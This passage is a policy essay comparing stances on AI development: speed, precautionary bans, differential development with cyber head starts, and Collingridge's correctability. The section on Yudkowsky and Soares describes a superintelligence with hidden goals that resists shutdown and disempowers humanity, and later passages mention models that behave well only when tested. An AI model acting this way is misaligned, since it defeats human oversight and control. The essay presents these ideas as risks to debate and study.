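Anthropic's work on protein design has had a more direct outside check. Claude designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets, and some worked for 14 of them, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Twist Bioscience, an outside supplier that Anthropic selected, made and tested 1,260 of the designs in less than three weeks. Attaching to a target is an early step towards a drug, and most candidates fail later.

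Claude also helped Anthropic's researchers find vaults in bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Vaults are barrel-shaped protein particles whose function is unknown. In the laboratory, seven of the candidate proteins assembled into vault-like particles. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and advises the project, said it was hard to tell how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money. None of these findings has yet helped a patient.

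AI has gone further in mathematics, where researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explained that the model had only found solutions other people had already published. A year later, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts containing the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

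The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42 percent of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

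Even when a proof passes in Lean, a person must still check that the code states the right theorem. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, though Hansen thinks the code contains a real solution.

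In November, five outside physicists accepted another OpenAI proof, which puts equations used throughout particle physics on a firm mathematical footing. They had checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The physicist Edward Witten called the result a "very important milestone" that is unlikely to change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. So the best-verified achievements of AI research in 2026 are real, but they are far from the cures that the case for speed depends on.

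In software, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Testing, review and deciding what to build may now be the bottlenecks. Supporters of moving fast can reply that firms need time to reorganise, as factories took decades to make good use of electric motors. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that more research activity will bring an equal rise in cures.

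### Errors that nobody survives

The main objection to trial and error is that people have to survive an error to learn from it. If an AI system permanently took control from humanity, people might understand exactly what had gone wrong but be unable to fix it. Wildavsky's argument also works best when trials are small and separate. If a hundred factories each try a different process, a few may have accidents and the others can avoid the same mistake. An AI company may release one model to hundreds of millions of people, so any flaw in it reaches them all at once.

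Wildavsky faced an early version of this objection after the accident at Three Mile Island. In a letter to *American Scientist* four days later, he denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All" (Wildavsky 1979, *Trial Without Error*). He argued that accidents show risk is part of life, and that the new fear of dangers came more from people than from the world, since dangers were unlikely to have risen so quickly in so many areas at once. Perrow drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same accident. But engineers survived Three Mile Island and changed how they trained operators, so it is the kind of error people can learn from.

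A better reply from Wildavsky's defenders is that blocking a trial removes protection along with danger. A model that can design vaccines might stop a pandemic, for instance, and a society that halts AI would face existing dangers without such defences. Developers can also make the trials smaller by releasing gradually stronger models and fixing each one's faults before building the next.

This reply is convincing for harms that stay limited. It is much less convincing for a trial that could kill everyone, because Wildavsky's test, that a policy must save more people than it kills, applies to moving fast as well as to caution. He also accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance. His followers therefore need to show that AI's worst errors would not call for such prevention, and they cannot do so by appealing to a general preference for resilience.

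### What would change a supporter's mind

People can expect great benefits from AI without favoring rapid development. In 2026, Amodei, who made the forecast about biology, called for slower development. He had written in 2024 that the risks were the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future.

The case for speed on Wildavsky's grounds depends on how AI fails. If minor incidents give warning of serious ones, and repairs to one model also protect the next, trial and error is working. The case is much weaker if a model does grave harm of a kind that weaker models showed no sign of, or if the same fault keeps returning after developers thought they had fixed it.

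Disappointing benefits should also weaken the case for moving fast. If biologists were still making about one major discovery a year several years after powerful AI arrived, a delay would lead to far fewer deaths than Andreessen supposes. It would also lead to far fewer deaths if most new treatments came from specialised medical tools, because a limit on the most capable general models could exempt those tools. And if AI made countries much richer but they spent little of the money on protection, supporters could no longer assume that growth pays for safety.

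## The case for holding back

Supporters of holding back put the burden of proof on developers, and would forbid the most dangerous technologies until developers show that they are safe. They want this rule for inventions that could fail in a way nobody would survive to correct, because trial and error can't make those safe. Few of them want it for vaccines or batteries.

### Jonas and the worse prognosis

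The philosopher Hans Jonas developed an ethics for this position in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that earlier moral thinking dealt mostly with near-term effects on people nearby, whereas modern technology can change the conditions of life for all future generations. *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004) quotes his imperative that the effects of our actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

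Nobody can calculate the effects of a truly new technology from past cases, so Jonas proposed giving the worse prognosis priority over the better one when everything is at stake. He also recommended a "heuristics of fear", the practice of deliberately imagining the worst outcomes, because people often notice what they value only when they might lose it. According to Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he held that nobody may ever gamble with the "existence or essence of man as a whole". The word "essence" extends this prohibition beyond survival, so a future in which people lived comfortably while machines made every important decision might also violate it.

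Jonas knew that almost any action puts other people at some risk. He objected to staking everything they have for the sake of an improvement, since people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He made an exception for a leader who risks a nation's existence to save it from destruction. By this reasoning, curing cancer could never justify risking extinction, but preventing an approaching catastrophe might, if only AI could prevent it.

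### Joy's relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought similar fears to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large industrial effort, but Joy feared that the newer technologies would require little more than knowledge. He also feared that their products could copy themselves, so that a single mistake or attack might spread without limit.

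Joy's remedy was "relinquishment". The only realistic alternative he could see was to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge (quoted in Danaylov, 2010, *Bill Joy At TED*). He was encouraged by the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published within weeks, dismisses relinquishment as unrealistic. None of Joy's three technologies has since caused a catastrophe on the scale he feared, but this is weak evidence against him because he didn't expect computers powerful enough for the worst dangers until around 2030.

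### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which first worked on designing a friendly AI and later concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

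Developers build a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably read the model's goals from those numbers. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced a species that invented contraception. Whatever goals a superintelligence had, it would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. It could therefore destroy humanity without hating anyone, and people would be unable to stop it. Developers would also have to succeed at the first attempt, because they can practise only on systems too weak to take over.

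Amodei has replied that people who don't build AI systems every day badly misjudge how easily a neat argument about AI can turn out wrong. Häggström quotes this reply in *Full speed ahead!* and complains that Amodei never says which step of the argument his experience refutes. The complaint is fair, but long arguments do become less certain with each step. If five steps were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. That is well short of the certainty in the book's title, but most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a far smaller chance of crashing. Someone can therefore reject the title and still want development to stop.

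### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

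Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of that month, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures in mid-June 2026, but the Statement's own website showed 71,390 in late July, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The larger total may include signatures collected elsewhere.

Polls are a better guide to public buy-in than signatures. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that the organisers' polling found 64 percent agreement with the Statement's position and 5 percent support for the status quo. In a survey published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026, 76 percent of respondents agreed that AI systems must not be designed to improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or do several other dangerous things. Both polls may be biased, because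 campaigners published them and people tend to agree with statements read to them. But bias is unlikely to explain all of a 64 to 5 lead, so the public has probably not yet bought in.

Scientific consensus is harder to judge. The Statement names nobody to decide when consensus exists, and scientists can't test a superintelligence before someone builds one. They would have to rely on theory and on tests of weaker systems, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not trust. If the two are right, the prohibition could last for generations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, reads the Statement more mildly. In Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, he says it is only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

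### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers have argued for decades about the precautionary principle, which the Statement applies to AI. The principle's weak form appears in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Almost anyone can accept this form, because governments lose an excuse for doing nothing but can still decide which measures are worth their cost.

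The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. It also applies to threats that are neither serious nor irreversible, according to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*. The weak form lets a government restrict a pesticide before anyone has proved that it causes harm, while the strong form bars the manufacturer from selling the pesticide until it has proved it safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong form of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease. If the regulator must forbid everything that might do harm, it must forbid both selling the drug and withholding it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the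 risks and overlook the rest.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden of proof makes firms investigate the dangers of their products. Drug regulation shows that this can work, since regulators demand evidence from manufacturers and still approve many drugs. Firms can therefore meet the burden with evidence, so it need not paralyse anyone. But someone must still decide how much evidence is enough, and patients may die while companies gather it, so Sunstein's trade-off remains.

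### A rule for catastrophes only

Another reply keeps the strong principle but confines it to irreversible catastrophes. Sunstein himself later supported a version of this. Governments would weigh ordinary risks against one another as usual, and would apply the principle only to the possible end of civilisation.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, set out conditions under which it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. People must lack reliable probabilities, the other options must have outcomes people can't accept, and people must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, but this is a judgment, and other scientists deny that superintelligence is coming.

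The condition about gains is much harder to meet, because someone with a fatal illness cares a lot about a cure. Häggström quotes Bostrom's figure that 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom's retort to Yudkowsky and Soares that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". If only people now alive count, stopping AI also ends in the irreversible loss of all of them, and Sunstein's objection applies again.

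Häggström answers that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of extinction in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. At a minimum, he wants the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a good reply to a company that would take the gamble on everyone's behalf, but a weaker reply to a dying patient whom the majority outvotes.

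The narrower principle also gives no clear answer if delay itself could lead to extinction. Suppose that superintelligence built today would carry a 10 percent chance of extinction, and that waiting ten years would add a 1 percent chance of extinction from something AI could have prevented, such as an engineered pandemic. Waiting is then safer only if it lowers the risk from AI to below about 9.1 percent, because 1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.091) is about 0.10. Ten years of safety research might easily achieve that, but the precautionary principle offers no way to judge whether it would, so someone has to estimate and compare the probabilities.

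So the narrower principle can justify a pause if the pause makes AI much safer and extinction is far worse than the deaths that delay would cause, but it is a poor justification for a permanent ban. If humanity needs superintelligence to achieve most of its potential, giving up superintelligence forever would also be an existential catastrophe, and the principle would rule out both building it and giving it up.

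### How long to stop

Some supporters of holding back want a permanent ban. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would also pause work on the most advanced AI below that level until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order companies to disconnect or disable dangerous systems, and some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

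The bill was still in committee in November, and Sanders intends to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. One difficulty with enforcing it, TechRadar adds, is that regulators would have to decide how broad a system's abilities must be before it becomes illegal, since computers have long outperformed people at particular tasks. The bill's supporters differ on how long a ban should last. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed it, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

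Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that halts development until people understand far better how to control what they are building. Others ask for less. An open letter in March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the companies carried on. In *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, November 2026), Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety startup, supports a "temporary, global pause". *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, from Team Human, a campaign led by popular online video creators, asks only for a global slowdown through international agreements.

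How long a ban on superintelligence should last depends on what it is for. If it is meant to give researchers time to solve a technical problem, it should end when they solve it. If it is meant to give society time to prepare for cyberattacks and engineered diseases, a few years might be enough, provided governments build the defences. Only someone who thinks superintelligence would be bad even under perfect control has a clear reason to ban it forever.

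### Knowledge and rivals

A technology can be prohibited without anyone forgetting how to build it. Critics of relinquishment object that such knowledge can't be unlearned, a point Bostrom also makes with his urn metaphor. But physicists have understood nuclear weapons for decades, and only nine states have them, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. The most capable AI models similarly require huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can manufacture.

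This barrier gets lower as researchers find more efficient methods. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. A ban that limited only the largest data centres would gradually stop working. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and want to restrict research into more efficient AI as well, so their proposal resembles Joy's limits on knowledge.

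Critics also say that if one country stops, another will build superintelligence first. Americans usually have China in mind. But if nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and its rivals have as much reason to stop as it does. McKee-Reid makes this argument and says that China is also concerned about existential risk. If the winner could control superintelligence, losing the race might be disastrous, and a government that thought so would be reluctant to stop alone. Most supporters of a halt therefore want an international one, though it is unclear whether anyone could enforce it. Biologists agreed to pause some genetic research in the 1970s, but they were not competing for military power.

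### Evidence that would count

Someone who supports the Statement's conditions would be most persuaded by a reliable way to identify an AI model's goals before it acts on them. Researchers could test such a method by having one team train models with hidden goals and another team look for them. If the second team kept succeeding as the models became more capable, scientists would have a basis for consensus. The case for a ban would become stronger if models behaved well only when they detected that they were being tested.

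Yudkowsky and Soares are harder to persuade, because they expect a dangerous AI to be manageable while it is weak. They and the optimists both predict more years without a catastrophe, so those years do little to show who is right. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect safety methods to fail once models become much more capable, so a method that kept working without repairs through several large increases in capability would be real evidence against their view.

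Supporters of a pause should also doubt the policy if it produces no better safety methods while less careful developers catch up. Evidence about safety will not persuade everyone, though. Sanders also objects that AI gives a handful of companies too much power, and a perfectly obedient superintelligence could give its owners even more.

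## The case for choosing what gets built first

Advocates of differential technological development think the order in which technologies arrive matters more than how fast AI advances, because a dangerous technology does less harm if people already have protection against it. Supporters of speed and restraint argue mostly about how fast AI should advance.

### From Bostrom to Buterin

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that people probably can't prevent a technology with great commercial value, but can influence how soon it arrives and what arrives before it. He wanted defences against nanotechnological weapons in place before many independent states could build the weapons. In 2019 he added that it also matters who develops a technology "and in what context" (quoted in Wen, *Differential technology development*, 2024).

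Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in a paper also titled *Differential technology development*, sort technologies by their effect on risk. In the case of climate change, coal power increases risk. Equipment that captures a power station's carbon dioxide is a safety technology because it changes the dangerous technology itself. A sea wall is a defensive technology because it protects people without changing the power station. Solar panels are a substitute that provides the same electricity at less risk.

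To use the policy, people must be able to identify what a technology does and change when it arrives relative to others. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, even late in the spread of a harmful technology. Solar power supports this conclusion, since its price fell by more than four fifths in the 2010s after decades of public support from governments that already knew coal was causing harm. Those governments didn't have to predict the harm, but they acted too late to prevent much of it. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, renames the idea and keeps low-emission technologies as the main example.

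Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought the idea to a wider audience in *My techno-optimism* (2023), published a month after Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that even a decade of delay would be very harmful, but he denies that the pursuit of profit will lead people to the right technologies. He writes that new technologies often fix the problems of older ones, but only because people deliberately work on the fixes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he compared humanity to a traveller with a bear behind and a fork in the road ahead, who will die by standing still or by taking the wrong road.

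Buterin calls his position "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants protection that works without a powerful central authority, unlike the universal surveillance that Bostrom has considered. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) imagines air filters, portable virus detectors and voluntary isolation stopping an epidemic in 2042 within two months. These measures don't require anyone to work out in advance who might release a virus. As an illustration, if each patient would normally infect three people and filters prevent half of those infections, the number falls to 1.5. If masks and isolation prevent 40 percent of the rest, it falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks.

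Buterin thinks the best objection to his essay came from AI safety researchers. They argued that the world could build all these defences if it had half a century to prepare, but that superintelligence might be only six years away, so someone must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin partly concedes this. He now supports legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that is not enough, an emergency ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He thinks both would only gain time, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

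### Choosing technology that helps workers

Bostrom and Buterin compare technologies mainly by how dangerous they are, but the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are more concerned with technologies that work as intended and still leave many people worse off. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that the people who control investment steer technology to suit their own vision and interests, and that the gains spread widely only when others have enough power to demand a share. In Britain's early factories, for example, working hours grew longer while real wages barely rose for decades. Conditions improved when newer industries needed more workers and those workers gained unions and votes.

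Acemoglu and Johnson explain the stagnant wages by distinguishing average from marginal productivity. Suppose ten workers make 100 chairs a day, and the owner installs machines that let two workers make 120. Output per worker rises from 10 to 60. But if a third worker would add no chairs, the owner has no reason to hire one or to raise wages to attract one. A machine that creates new tasks for people gives the owner reason to do both, because each extra worker then adds output.

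Acemoglu and Johnson also think that US taxes encourage too much automation by falling more heavily on labour than on equipment and software. Suppose, with invented figures, that a job costs $100 in wages plus 25 percent tax, and a machine could do it for $110 plus 5 percent tax. The worker costs the firm $125 and the machine $115.50, so the firm automates even though the machine costs more before tax. Acemoglu and Johnson would make these taxes more equal and subsidise technology that makes workers more useful. Unlike the subsidies, equal taxes don't require officials to predict which inventions will help workers.

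### Order, access and design

The simplest way to choose a direction is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in three years and the protection against it in four, which leaves one unprotected year. Delaying both by a year leaves the same gap. Bringing the protection forward by a year, or delaying only the danger by a year, closes it. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes this from making progress more gradual. A developer might slow down after each breakthrough to give people time to notice it, without changing what comes first.

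A company can also choose an order within its own research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that devotes 50 percent of its computing power to making AI more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. In the AI Futures Project's example of development at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over the period. In a scenario where the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent.

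Both reductions roughly halve the cumulative hazard. Safety research does more good when it is done early because its findings make every later model less dangerous. But the size of the reduction depends on the effect of that research, which has not yet been measured.

Controlling access to a technology that already exists is different from choosing which technology gets built first. Hospitals can buy fentanyl that the public can't. Similarly, an AI company can give defenders a new capability some months before releasing it to everyone else.

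Design determines what a product does for whoever has it. A DNA synthesizer can be built to block known dangerous sequences, and a medical AI tool can help a nurse do work that once required a doctor. Buterin wants developers, for now, to build AI as a tool that extends human thinking rather than as a highly autonomous agent. He prefers making users liable for harm they do with AI, because they would then demand systems they can control. He also suggests making people liable if an AI system hijacks their poorly secured computers, which would give them a reason to buy protection.

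### A head start in cybersecurity

Defenders and attackers use the same skill to find flaws in software, so nobody can build the defensive version first. A company that wants defenders to have the skill first has to restrict access.

OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. It classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability and limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

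Defenders lose their head start when attackers can get an equally capable model without such limits. That model could well be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for misuse and ban users, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. It covers two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert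 about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, while V4-Pro did less well. AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and get people to install it within that time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reported in *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) that software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it told them about in 2021. Installation takes longer. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations needed about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws for which a patch was available, and that 8 percent were still open after a year. If finding the flaws takes another 30 days, which is a guess, the timetable looks like this:

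| | Four-month head start | Seven-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| Days available | 122 | 213 |
| Finding the flaws | 30 | 30 |
| Writing the fixes | 52 | 52 |
| Days left for installation | 40 | 131 |
| Flaws fixed in time | Fewer than half | More than half, but less than 92 percent |

A four-month head start is about two weeks too short to fix even half the flaws. A seven-month head start would protect most systems, but attackers need only some of the unprotected ones. These repair times predate the strongest AI models. Those models may write fixes faster, but they may also report more flaws than software makers can handle. Equipment in hospitals and factories often takes much longer to fix, because operators can't easily switch it off.

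The calculation assumes that defenders begin work on the day a model comes out. If only a small group has access, a software maker outside that group can't start until a member reports a flaw. The calculation assumes that attackers wait for an open-weight model, but they might steal a closed one or get around its safeguards. It also assumes that the later model will find the same flaws. If that model finds different ones, the earlier repairs won't protect against them. Even a successful repair can help attackers, who may learn of the flaw by studying the published fix before many users have installed it.

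The gap could also change. AISI's comparison included closed models only up to February 2026. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had not matched them. In a later British and American evaluation, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The head start may therefore be longer than seven months for the newest models. If the old gap applied to Astra, open-weight models would match that model between January and April 2027.

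A lead of a given number of months is also a larger lead in capability when progress is fast. AISI measures cyber capability partly by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can complete reliably. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of 8 months. At the faster rate, a closed model four to seven months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Defenders may therefore have more flaws to repair in the same number of months.

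A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models that AISI used for comparison, and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro. Although V4-Pro is weaker, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with a stronger model. But the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, so attacking a well-defended company would be harder.

### Where the policy could go wrong

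Critics object that attackers can often use defensive tools too. This is true of tools that find software flaws but much less true of air filters or sea walls, so supporters can prioritize protections that are of little use to an attacker. Defenders also have some advantages when both sides use the same tool. A software maker can check its own code before releasing it, and a flaw is useless to attackers once everyone has repaired it. These advantages depend on people making the repairs, so early access without the money and staff to act on the results could do more harm than good.

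Safety research can also speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the better ones, came partly from safety researchers and helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Gan finds that such side effects matter a good deal when a regulator has to fix a rule in advance, because they change what the rule costs. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a related worry. If outsiders do safety work after a company has settled its plans, the work makes survival more likely. But a company that expects this help may build something more dangerous. For example, if outside research halves the hazard and the company responds with a model twice as hazardous, the overall hazard stays the same.

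The best reply is that some safety work, such as tests for hidden goals and better security against theft, adds little to capability. Funders can favour such work, and companies can decide how capable a model to build before they know how much outside help they will get. The reply is weaker for methods that make AI more obedient, since customers want obedience too.

A more basic objection is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which technology will protect people. Slowing dangerous research can also slow protection, as when researchers need a virus to develop a vaccine for it. Sandbrink and colleagues reply that people can often identify a harm after a technology has begun to spread and still change what comes next. This works for pollution, but not for a catastrophe that comes without warning. For those cases, supporters do better to fund protection useful against many threats, such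 as cleaner indoor air, than to rely on a prediction about one.

Finally, whoever chooses the order gains power. OpenAI decided which testers would have Astra's strongest cyber functions, and a company in that position could favour its customers or its own government. Unchained reports that Buterin has complained of plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". For *My techno-optimism*, he asked people on three social media platforms whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. He offered three possible monopolists, and people overwhelmingly preferred delay to each. These informal polls show little about the wider public, but they do show that some people who like technology would accept a long delay to avoid a monopoly.

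This objection is hard to answer because the policy works best when power is already concentrated. Delay may be difficult unless one developer or a few cooperating developers lead the field, according to a passage quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*. Public rules for who qualifies as a defender would help, as would a way to appeal to someone outside the company. When governments pay for protection, they can also spread the choice among many funders. The company could still withhold a capability, but abuse would be easier to notice.

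### Testing whether order helps

Cybersecurity allows an unusually direct test. Defenders with early access can't examine all software at once, so they could take 200 similar programs and choose 100 at random to examine first. When an open-weight model caught up, researchers could run it on all 200 and count the remaining flaws. If it found ten flaws per program in the other 100 and three in the 100 examined first, the head start would have removed 70 percent of the exposure. If it found nine per program in the 100 examined first, early access would have achieved very little, perhaps because the new model was finding different flaws.

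A test like this would miss attackers who had obtained a strong model some other way. If they were already using a model with Astra's level of skill before any open-weight model reached that level, the restriction would mostly keep out honest defenders.

Acemoglu and Johnson's proposal is harder to test, because firms automate for many reasons. If one US state taxed labour and machines equally and its neighbours did not, economists could compare wages and the number of new tasks firms created for workers. For safety research, it would be useful to record whether each new method reduced faults in later models, and whether developers responded by building more dangerous models sooner.

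## The case for correcting harms as they appear

Choosing which technologies to develop first requires someone to judge, before a technology is in wide use, whom it will protect or harm. The British scholar David Collingridge doubted that anyone could do this reliably. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he recommended building technologies so that people can easily change them once harms appear.

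### The dilemma of control

People can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while they can still change the technology. Collingridge observed that this is rarely the case. Early on, people can easily change the technology but know too little about its effects to justify changing it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his conclusion that by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

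Both problems come from the way a technology spreads. Its effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build it into social and economic life, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*. But people also come to depend on it more as they build it in.

Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908, engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted what millions of cars would do to the air. Today the harm is well known, but people have built suburbs, shops and workplaces on the assumption that everyone drives. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others.

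### How to stay able to change course

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to predict the effects of a new technology, so he looked for qualities of a decision that people can judge without knowing the future. He wanted people to start with decisions they could reverse. When nobody knows what it would cost to correct a mistake, he thought people should prefer the option with low fixed costs, because they would lose less by abandoning it.

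They should then proceed in small steps. Collingridge studied nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the Space Shuttle, and identified warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital requirements and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Such projects may be efficient if the plan is right, but correcting them takes years.

The design should also leave room for error. Collingridge advised keeping several technologies available, so that nobody has to rely on just one, and choosing systems in which mistakes have little effect on the result.

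None of this helps unless someone notices the mistake, and some mistakes are hard to see. Planners who expect demand for electricity to rise sharply may build large power stations, and consumers then use the extra supply, which seems to confirm the forecast. Experts can also miss errors in a technology that their employers favour. Collingridge therefore wanted scrutiny to continue for as long as a technology was in use, and wanted affected groups to share power over it, each with a veto.

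Flexibility usually costs money. Suppose a country expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity. One large plant costs $5 billion, while ten small ones cost $600 million each, or $6 billion. If the forecast is right, the large plant saves $1 billion. If the country turns out to need only half as much, it can stop after five small plants and spend $2 billion less than it would have on the large one. On average, the small plants are cheaper if the chance of that error is more than one in three.

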